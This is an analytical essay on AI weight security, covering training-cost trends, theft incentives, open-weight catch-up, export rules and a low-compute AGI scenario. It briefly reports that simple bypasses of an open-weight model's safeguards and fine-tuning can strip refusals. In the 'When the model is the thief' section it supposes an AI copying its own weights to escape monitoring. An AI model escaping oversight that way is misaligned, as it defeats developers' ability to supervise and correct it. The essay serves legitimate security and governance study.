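If budgets stay constant and everyone has equal access to improvements, the time lag between actors doesn't change. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget stays 50 months behind if the cost of training a given model falls 3-fold a year. If only the leader raises its spending, by 2.4 times a year, the follower falls another five months behind every year.

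The best followers have done much better than that, trailing by only about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have raised their own budgets and trained on American models' answers, both of which the simple version of the model leaves out. The lead can therefore grow in dollars while staying about the same in months. Even a short lag can be a large difference in ability, since the four months equaled eight points on Epoch's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

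### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues argue from the performance effect that if dangerous abilities mostly appear in the most capable general models, the few companies that spend the most will discover them first. That leaves what they call a critical period between a company discovering a dangerous ability and the ability spreading to people who would misuse it. Governments can use this period to test models, require developers to share what they find, screen orders for synthetic DNA or pay for better defences.

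The argument depends on developers noticing what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues admit that without rigorous testing, some dangers may become apparent only after release, when malicious users also have access. Stronger models also don't guarantee a defence. A system that is very good at predicting protein structures may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker system helped design.

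In hacking, the critical period has recently lasted months. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. The American government's CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

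Its successor, GLM-5.3, arrived in August. Z.ai initially limited access to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Epoch's broader index of hacking ability had it six to seven months behind. The two results may differ partly because a single test has limits. Pilz and colleagues note that when leaders approach a performance ceiling, as they did long ago on reading handwritten digits, extra spending gains them little and followers catch up.

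### A fixed danger or a rival's lead

Whether the falling cost of reproducing a model undermines the case for guarding its weights depends on the threat. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates policies aimed at a fixed capability from policies aimed at the frontier. The ability to help a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed capability, and containing it gets harder as the cost of building a model that has it falls each year.

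To explain why permanent control would fail, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that as development gets cheaper, governments regulating developers would have to oversee ever smaller actors, which would be difficult and undesirable.

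Guarding weights therefore delays a danger that stays fixed. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer and wants societies to use it to stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease and better secure power grids and other infrastructure. She favours modest delays in the open release of new capabilities, to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities, so that the work can start earlier. She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

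In the formula for the delay, C has to be the cost of reaching the dangerous level, which may be less than the cost of the newest model. Suppose a $500 million model is well past that level and a $100 million model would just reach it. At the 10-fold rate, an actor with $5 million then waits about 16 months instead of 24. A developer that bases its estimate on the cost of its best model will overestimate the delay. It also has to protect every model above the dangerous level for the whole period, including models it has stopped selling.

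If the fear is that a rival state will catch up, the newest model matters and the access effect is little reassurance. The rival gains nothing from matching an old model cheaply when everyone else can do the same. The saving from stealing the newest model grows as long as leaders' budgets do. Pilz and colleagues note that even a marginal advantage can bring outsized rewards in a contest where only relative strength counts. Guarding each model is then urgent for a short time, until competitors or public models overtake it, but the task starts again with every new model.

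Hacking has features of both cases. An attack that worked last year may fail against defenders who have since used a better model to repair their software, so the level of capability that is dangerous rises over time, but only where someone does the repairs. Toner thinks frontier models can defend against weaker ones to some extent, and treats this as one part of preparation rather than a substitute for it.

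### Whether some weights will always be worth guarding

Brundage argues that some weights will always need very strong protection. He gives several possible reasons, including sensitive training data and sensitive uses. The economic one is that leading companies will keep training models that cost far more than their followers can spend. He thinks distillation sometimes won't be enough to copy such a model, for example when a lot depends on the large base model underneath. He also separates whether today's weights are worth guarding from whether to develop the means to guard them. Security technology takes time to build, so a company that waits until it has a model worth protecting will start too late.

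Banerjee has the best reply to the economic argument. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the most capable weights are worth little more than weights anyone can download. Theft saves the cost of training only if the thief would otherwise have paid it, and few actors would spend a billion dollars on something they could download a few months later. On this view, most thieves would gain a head start of a few months, which is worth far less to them than the $2.8 billion saving calculated above.

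The reply is convincing for most actors and most models. It fails when a few months matter a great deal, as with an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee himself makes this exception. In his illustration, the model makes research five times as fast. With enough chips, a rival that used such a model for four months would do research that would otherwise have taken it 20 months, and it might then no longer need to wait for the next public release. Amodei similarly suggests that a country's temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help to build better ones.

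The word "always" is harder to defend. Brundage's economic reason holds as long as extra spending keeps producing abilities that matter and the leaders keep some of those abilities out of public models. If useful performance reached a ceiling, the access effect would continue and the leaders' advantage would shrink until their newest weights were worth no more than anyone else's. The jumps that AISI measured in April 2026 suggest that AI hacking ability, at least, is not close to a ceiling.

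## Reasons to guard weights that do not rest on cost

Some reasons for guarding weights are not about the price of training. A thief can use the model without the owner's supervision, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. One way to test how much these reasons depend on cost is to ask what guarding today's best model would still achieve if anyone could train its equal for $10,000.

### Safeguards that a thief can remove

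A developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor customers and, as AISI points out, can no longer improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses the same control over the thief's copy. The only safeguard that remains in a copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tried to make such safeguards resistant to tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their methods.

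Recent tests show how much the developer's control matters. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways around the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and none worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task until AISI asked again a few times. Part of Claude's advantage probably comes from the monitoring around the model, which someone who stole the weights would not have.

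If training cost $10,000, however, an attacker could train an equal model without the refusals and run it unsupervised. Guarding the weights therefore keeps an unsupervised model only from people who can run one but can't train one. That group is large today, because a file the size of Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 20 H100s, which rent for roughly $40 an hour at $2 per chip, while training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million. As training gets cheaper, the group will shrink, starting with its richest members.

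Those members could also do the most with stolen weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues, who work for either Z.ai or the safety organisation Concordia AI, add that one person who strips out a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others. Those others don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

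*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the objection that attackers can also remove safeguards without having the weights. In 2024 researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI sold only as a service but allowed customers to fine-tune. A company that protects its weights but sells loosely supervised fine-tuning remains exposed to much the same risk. However, it can inspect the training examples that customers upload and close their accounts, which it cannot do with someone who has stolen the weights.

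One part of the safeguards argument holds even if a comparable model is cheap to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open weights to find flaws in similar closed models, because the owner's controls make such flaws harder to find through the service. Someone with a company's weights could search them for inputs that get past the safeguards of the version its customers use. A separately trained model of equal ability would probably be less useful for this, since its flaws would differ. The danger lasts as long as the owner keeps the stolen model, or a close relative of it, in service.

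Developers can also make a model less dangerous if its weights leak. According to the 2025 update, there is some evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pre-training data protects open-weight models more robustly than later training does. Filtering seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that cannot recognise faulty code would also program poorly.

### A copy that nobody can recall

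A developer can publish a private model at any time but cannot make a published one private again. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more conservative warning levels in pre-release tests for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai endorsed this advice in November 2026, about two months after it published GLM-5.3. Flaws are also harder to correct in a published model, because everyone who holds a copy has to choose to install the repair, whereas a company that hosts its model can repair it for every user at once.

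A leak is the same irreversible step, taken without the owner's consent. Permanence alone does not make a leak serious. If anyone could build an equal model for $10,000, a leak would be just as permanent but would hardly matter. If someone had leaked Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, in April 2026, the copies would still be circulating. But by September people could legally download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks, so the harm of the leak would have come mostly from what people did with Mythos Preview in the months between.

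Weights cannot be recalled once they are out, and this matters most when nobody yet knows what a model can do. If testers discover a dangerous ability three months after launch, a developer that still controls the weights can restrict access that day, but if the weights are out, it can only warn people. Being able to restrict access later is a good reason to keep a new model private at first, but it too loses its value once others hold models with the same undiscovered ability.

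Most thieves would have reason to keep a stolen model to themselves, but Banerjee mentions activists who would steal weights to publish them. This would spread a capability further than theft by an intelligence agency, which would keep the model secret to avoid the diplomatic damage of revealing it. Banerjee thinks a break-in by activists very unlikely, unless AI comes to help attackers so much more than defenders that weak groups can get into the leading companies.

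### Theft before release

Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models, especially ones that speed up AI research, because the public can't download an equivalent. Mythos Preview came close to fitting this exception, since few outsiders could use it.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. It could build complete working attacks on software without human help, so Anthropic gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, as Axios reported, said it would hold back the weights for another two weeks to strengthen its safety and security controls. If Z.ai kept to that plan, the defenders had a head start of a little under five months over anyone who downloaded the weights.

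The lead may have lasted longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* implies that open-weight models in August had only caught up with models from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's figure comes from an index that combines many tests, while Fasano and colleagues looked at the ability to build whole attacks, which Mythos Preview was known for. A defender worried about whole attacks should probably plan on the shorter figure from Fasano and colleagues.

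People disagree about how much such a head start matters. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He had expected more security incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Then October brought so many critical vulnerability disclosures, including ones in the code-hosting platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

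October does not settle the question. Defenders disclose vulnerabilities too, and a count of disclosures doesn't show which model, if any, found them. But Lambert's own description contains a case for guarding the weights. If publishing Mythos Preview in April would have brought the trouble forward by several months, attackers would have had the model while defenders were still looking for those 10,000 flaws. (Finding a flaw is also only the first step, since someone has to write the repair and users have to install it.)

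This reason would still apply if computation were free. Others would still have to work out how to build the new model, and guarding the weights would stop a thief from skipping that work. But this would protect the developer's lead only until others discovered or learned the method.

Guarding the weights is not enough to keep this lead. A group used Mythos Preview without authorisation through a contractor's access, which even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed where the model was located from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access on 23 April and had apparently not used the model for attacks.

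### When the model is the thief

Banerjee's list of possible attackers includes the model itself. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might copy its own weights to computers they do not monitor, where it could act without constraint. Banerjee does not estimate how likely this is.

Cheap training does little to weaken the concern that a particular system will escape supervision, because a competitor's equally capable model would not prevent the escape. The escaped copy would still need chips to run on, so a shortage of computing power would hinder it much as it hinders a human thief. However, cheap training could make protecting the leading companies' weights less effective overall, since a careless developer might build a similar system and leave it unsupervised from the start.

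The defences also differ, because measures against outside hackers assume that the owner can trust the software inside the data centre. That assumption fails when the threat is the AI system itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists to rank areas of work on AI security. They ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness the study of how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them.

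### When an old model is still dangerous

Nevo is right that a superseded model can still help someone do something terrible, since a model does not get worse with age. Whether guarding it still helps depends on what else has changed in the meantime.

One change is that people repair their software, and a flaw that a model found in April is useless against a computer whose owner has installed the repair. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert asks how much of the most important software people can repair during months of private access to such a model, and what they will never fix. The second part of the question supports Nevo, because many devices never receive updates and some software outlives the company that wrote it, so attackers can go on using an old model against these for years. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one of several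 steps in an attack. In his example, an attack on the Firefox browser works only if the attacker can get victims to visit a prepared website.

Other harms have no fix that people can install. Interconnects points out that people can already use open-weight image models to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent, and a better image model does not make those pictures less harmful. Help with a biological weapon would also stay dangerous as long as the world lacked good defences against the pathogen. Nevo's reply is strongest in cases like these.

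But the availability of equal models changes too. Once public models match the old model's dangerous abilities, guarding its weights protects nobody. Epoch AI found a lag of only about four months for general ability, but public models may take much longer to match an unusual skill that no open developer has trained for. If reproduction cost $10,000, Nevo's reply would be a reason to prepare defences but little reason to guard the weights.

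### Weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND's other reason for starting with the weights was that a large file that few people need to read is easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or from brokers who also sell to others. Brundage makes the same contrast, noting that a person can pass on an algorithmic secret in "a sentence or two". Copying a trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 32,000 years.

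Computers can copy weights quickly, but a data centre can limit how much data leaves it. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes. If a thief could smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, stealing a file of that size would take 156 days, about as long as open models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones. At one gigabyte a day, it would take more than four years. Even an imperfect limit can protect weights if the theft takes longer than the weights stay valuable.

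Small models get much less protection from their size. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, would take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so the same thief could steal it in a day and a half. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing, and the largest ones have, but the distilled versions that companies also make are easier to steal.

Stronger protection is still under development. Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip, so that even someone who controls the surrounding machine can't read them. In 2025 Brundage wrote that the available versions could not handle models of the size companies serve, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof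 hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among the ten areas they ranked most cost-effective, a ranking that also counts difficulty and how much work others are already doing. The specialists evidently think protecting weights is important but expect it to be hard.

Feasibility, though, only determines where protection can work. A company could guard a terabyte of random numbers as easily as a frontier model, but nobody would gain anything by it. The reason to guard the weights must be something else, usually the cost gap or lead time.

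### Making theft dearer than rebuilding

Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, which gets easier as recreating it gets cheaper. To meet that standard for a $500 million model, a developer would at first have to stop something like the Stuxnet operation, but two years later would only have to stop a far cheaper attack.

The benefit of guarding weights also shrinks, because an attacker who cannot steal the model can rebuild it. If models cost $10,000 to train, an ordinary office lock might meet Brundage's goal, but meeting it would deny attackers almost nothing.

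Brundage's precedent is the nuclear arsenal. No terrorist has ever set off a stolen nuclear weapon in an American city, which he credits to heavy investment in security, including American help in locking up Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. One could object that bombs sit in storage while companies use their models all day. Brundage replies that deterrence requires weapons to be ready at short notice, and that governments have devoted billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years to keeping them both ready and secure. That is a fair argument that such security is possible, but a weapon on standby exchanges far less data with the outside world than a model with millions of customers.

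The comparison is weaker when it comes to what security achieves. A thief who steals a bomb has only that bomb, and its owner can tell that it is missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the thief can then make any number of further copies. Someone who can't steal a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build one, which is hard to make and doesn't get three times cheaper each year, as reproducing a model does. Guarding weights is therefore closer to guarding bombs in the world Toner imagines, where building a new one takes less uranium each year.

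Brundage's other example is closer to the engineering problem of protecting weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, hold secret cryptographic keys that would be worth billions to a thief, and they use these keys every day without exposing them. Model weights could sit behind a similar barrier that lets questions in and answers out. But a key is small enough to stay inside one protected device, and its owner can revoke it after a theft. Nobody can train an equivalent key, so its value, unlike that of weights, does not depend on how fast a competitor catches up.

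## If capability comes from algorithms that need little computing power

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI will replace language models and need so little computing power that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train it. This is close to the thought experiment of a frontier model that anyone could train for $10,000. Guarding weights makes sense if the dangerous capability is in the weights, but in Byrnes's scenario the valuable thing is a learning method, and anyone who knows it can produce the weights again on modest hardware.

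### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he infers that the algorithm can't be very complicated. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and nobody has turned one into a program that does anything comparable. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

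He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. People can learn from far less. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model trained without grammatical text would never start producing grammar.

Byrnes guesses that a method like the brain's could train a human-level AI with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so such an AI would need about 2 × 10²². A single gaming graphics card might take many months to do that, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. The guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and is the least certain number in his argument.

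He also expects the change to be sudden. Once the method does anything impressive, he thinks, another 0 to 30 person-years of work will turn it into superintelligence, AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far past that level took little more work. He thinks the new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away but adds that nobody knows.

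Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though the billions of dollars going into AI haven't uncovered it, because important ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases could have had wheels many years before they did, and confusion about how to infer causes from data lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He also doubts that language models will find the method themselves, because he expects them to remain a research aid much like a search engine.

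Byrnes has adjusted his view of language models a little. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he supposed that their power would have surprised him. He no longer says that they will plateau, since chess programs also keep getting better at chess. But he still thinks that they struggle more the further a task lies from their training data, and that this weakness will not go away.

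### Why the first version may need a data centre

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone to have an inefficient version of a new method before anyone has an efficient one, and to run it on the largest clusters available, perhaps combined with language models. He thinks a developer with a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

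He doesn't think that a simple core leads to quick progress either. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of how today's language models work, yet they still took many years to build. He also interprets the history of Go differently. During the training of AlphaGo Zero, playing strength rose by perhaps two to four standard deviations (a measure of distance from the average player) for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts, so the same gain would take almost 40,000 times more computation.

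Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo itself. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own view. It implies that language models will do a good deal of human work first, and that the new method will overtake them over a year or two using vast computing resources, rather than through the work of a small group in a basement.

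Another commenter argued that evolution keeps only changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm must be a collection of separate improvements. Researchers might then have to find these one by one, getting a slightly better AI each time. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the improvements would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it until the work was nearly finished. That is possible, but the reply assumes that the improvements are worth little separately, which is the point in dispute.

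The record of AI so far slightly favours Greenblatt. Capability has risen with computation, and companies have invested enormous sums because of this before any superintelligence exists, as people who expected gradual progress had predicted. Greenblatt thinks this shifts the odds by about two to one. Another commenter noted that several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, match it without substantially beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. But all of these designs learn from text in much the same way, so their results are weak evidence about a method that learns differently.

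Cheap versions have also tended to come after expensive ones, as the $73 model that matched GPT-2 did. Byrnes wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* partly to answer this objection. He found only modest gains in the core algorithm since the Transformer. From this he suggests that people get close to a method's best efficiency soon after they make it work, though he doesn't call this strong evidence.

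Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with less than 32 H100s' worth of computing power goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming that no richer group gets to powerful AI first and that the others are not deliberately holding back. He gives a 10% chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. The brain shows that a method needing little computing power can exist, but not that whoever finds the method will find that version first. Greenblatt has the stronger argument on that question.

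### What each control would still protect

If Byrnes is right, training would need too little computing power to be caught by any compute control that governments have seriously discussed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs above 10²², and put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The table extends their calculation, at $2 per chip-hour. The Grok 4 row uses Epoch AI's cost estimate, and the figure for a human lifetime is a rough one from the comments on Byrnes's post.

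| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 240 million | $490 million | 1,700 years |
| The proposed ban | 10²⁴ | 280,000 | $560,000 | 2 years |
| A human lifetime of brain activity | 3 × 10²³ | 84,000 | $170,000 | 7 months |
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 5,600 | $11,000 | 15 days |

A training run of the size Byrnes expects would legally need approval, but a group could finish it in two weeks on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. A lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Byrnes considers ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He thinks it would still help governments to know where the giant data centres are, but only marginally.

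Limits on chips would still affect how many copies of the AI a group could run. Byrnes expects a human-level copy to need about one gaming card, so a group with ten H100s could run at most a small team of copies, while a large company could run a huge number. But he thinks the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies, and that a capable AI could get more chips by earning money, renting them or stealing them.

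Guarding the weights would do little once the method was public, because an attacker with $11,000 could train their own model. While the method remained secret, the weights would still be worth stealing, since a thief could use the AI without knowing how to build one. They would also be easier to steal, because a model that runs on a gaming graphics card has to fit in the card's memory, often around 24 gigabytes.

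The remaining option is to keep the method secret. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because ideas are easy to pass on and employees take them along when they change jobs. Dividing knowledge among separate teams would slow the research it was meant to protect. The difficulty of keeping algorithms secret doesn't worry him much, because algorithms matter only when someone runs them on computing hardware, which governments can control to some extent, and uses them to make better weights. That reassurance fails in Byrnes's scenario, where the hardware is a few ordinary graphics cards and a leaked idea would be enough to build a capable system.

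Few people have worked on how to keep algorithms secret. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the field "significantly underdeveloped". A MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), says developers probably neglect it more than the security of weights, and lists basic open questions, such as what protection would cost and what anyone could do after a leak. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) would in principle protect the architecture and every stage of training, but expects attackers to go for the finished weights first. Putting the weights first suits models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but would be wrong for Byrnes's AI.

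Byrnes can see only one way to slow things down deliberately, which is for a single group with a large lead to keep its algorithms extremely secret and use the lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best. The secrecy would also prevent outsiders from assessing the method's risks, working on making it safe or preparing defences.

### Restricting the research

Secrecy inside one company doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from developing the same method. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments restrict the research itself. They argue that limits on computation aren't enough. As training takes less computation, the largest permitted cluster has to keep shrinking, until home computers become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress. They also concede that their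 proposed agreement "would not be robust" to the success of a different kind of AI, which would probably need far less computation.

Countries that signed would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for training it across scattered sites and designs for better AI chips. They would also ban funding, teaching or publishing such work. Applied research, such as a system for medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international body would decide which research is banned and could extend the ban to other approaches, including AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

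Enforcement would rely on watching people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the relevant skills are rare. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and about 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. These numbers are much less helpful if Byrnes is right to expect the discovery from researchers who play with toy models and post their results online, because millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

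The precedents are mixed. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which wanted to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite the arms-export rules that the United States used to restrict private cryptography until 1996. Byrnes seems to be describing the same rules when he says that restrictions failed to stop an algorithm from spreading and that the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

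Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate papers about toy models that the idea is hardly worth discussing. His scenario also suggests that officials would not know which papers to suppress, because the dangerous method would look unimportant until shortly before it worked. Campaigns against AI may even backfire by helping the researchers who are trying to replace language models. Byrnes complains that these researchers already describe their work in terms of safety and can present themselves as allies of anyone who dislikes language models.

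Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea, and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They respond to the objection that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by arguing that an unregulated race to superintelligence could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. This answers the objection only for readers who already think superintelligence is likely. The proposed research ban looks most workable when experiments need hundreds or thousands of chips, because inspectors can then check the chips as well as the people.

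### Better methods that still need large clusters

In a milder version of the scenario, a new method makes training much more efficient, but whoever has the most chips still has an advantage. The blogger Scott Alexander expects something like this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time working up to larger training runs. They now have the clusters, so a leading company that believed in a new method could quickly run it at full scale. Alexander thinks the companies already have proposals for new methods and will try them if language models stop improving. Growth in computation would then continue from where it left off.

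Greenblatt's sudden jump is an example. He equates two years of overall progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective computation. If a new method delivered that increase by itself, matching Grok 4 would cost $1.2 million instead of $490 million, and 1,000 H100s could do it in 25 days. Existing weights would lose most of their value to thieves who knew the method. But a company that spent $490 million training a model with the new method would get one that would have cost nearly $200 billion to train the old way, so its weights would be more worth guarding than any that exist today.

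Limiting access to chips would still work as a control at the frontier, since a leaked method would be of limited use to a group that could not run it at scale. But a group with $5 million, which could not build a model like Grok 4 today without starting from someone else's weights, could afford to build four of them with the new method. Whether such a group got a dangerous ability of that level would depend on how well the developer kept the method secret, and hardly at all on how well it guarded the weights of its old models. A developer in this position would do well to protect the method for as long as it can, even if Brundage is right that most such secrets aren't worth protecting. He allows that some are, at least for a while.

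Chip limits would also work less well if a group could spread one training run over many small sites. In April 2026, MIRI's governance team looked at this kind of covert distributed training as a way around an international pause.

### When AI does the rediscovering

A secret method protects its owner only until someone else works it out, and AI is making such methods easier to work out. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

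Suppose that rediscovering a method would take a team 30 person-years, or $7.5 million at $250,000 a year. If AI did 26% of the work at negligible cost, the total would fall to about $5.6 million, which changes little. If it did 90%, the total would be $750,000. Rediscovering a method is also much easier than discovering it if the team knows that it exists and roughly what it can do. However, running the AI could be expensive, and every idea needs an experiment. Experiments are cheap only if the method works at small scale, so AIs that do research would undermine secrecy fastest in the scenario that Byrnes describes.

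Whoever has the best models gets the saving first, which is another reason to guard those models' weights. Someone who stole a model good at AI research could use it to rediscover methods its owner had kept secret. But guarding the weights also gives only brief protection, since open-weight models soon catch up.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI systems of that August did not obviously seem capable enough for their research to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They expected that once systems were capable enough, governments would have to supervise how people use finished models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. Anthropic's estimate a year later suggests that AI systems are close to that point or have already passed it.

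### How to tell which case holds

The most informative fact would be how much computation went into the first model of a new kind that clearly does things language models can't. If it took about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what the largest companies use today, then chips and weights still matter. If it took close to 10²² FLOP, Byrnes was right, and few existing controls would apply.

How soon small groups match that model matters nearly as much. Moonshot AI passed Grok 4 in under seven months with a run that probably cost around $15 million, which is cheap for a company but far too expensive for a hobbyist. If university groups with a few dozen chips could match a new kind of model within weeks of learning how it works, guarding its weights would be nearly pointless.

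Small experiments could provide some evidence earlier. The Transformer favoured large training runs, and so the companies with the most chips. If a new method instead had a large advantage even in tiny runs and learned from little data, that would point towards Byrnes's scenario, while a method that helped only at scale would point towards Greenblatt's.

Byrnes warns against waiting for such evidence. He expects superintelligence to arrive at most about two years after the first results that seem relevant, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run will produce both.

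## How export rules and company security plans used the cost argument

The cost argument was briefly part of American law. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The rule is still the most detailed attempt to turn the cost gap into a legal test.

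### What the Diffusion Rule controlled

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule by citing American intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The cost of training is not among the rule's stated reasons, but it influenced the bureau's choice of what to control. According to *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, the weights of advanced models can come only from computationally intensive training that may take months, so the bureau saw control of the weights as key to keeping such models from adversaries.

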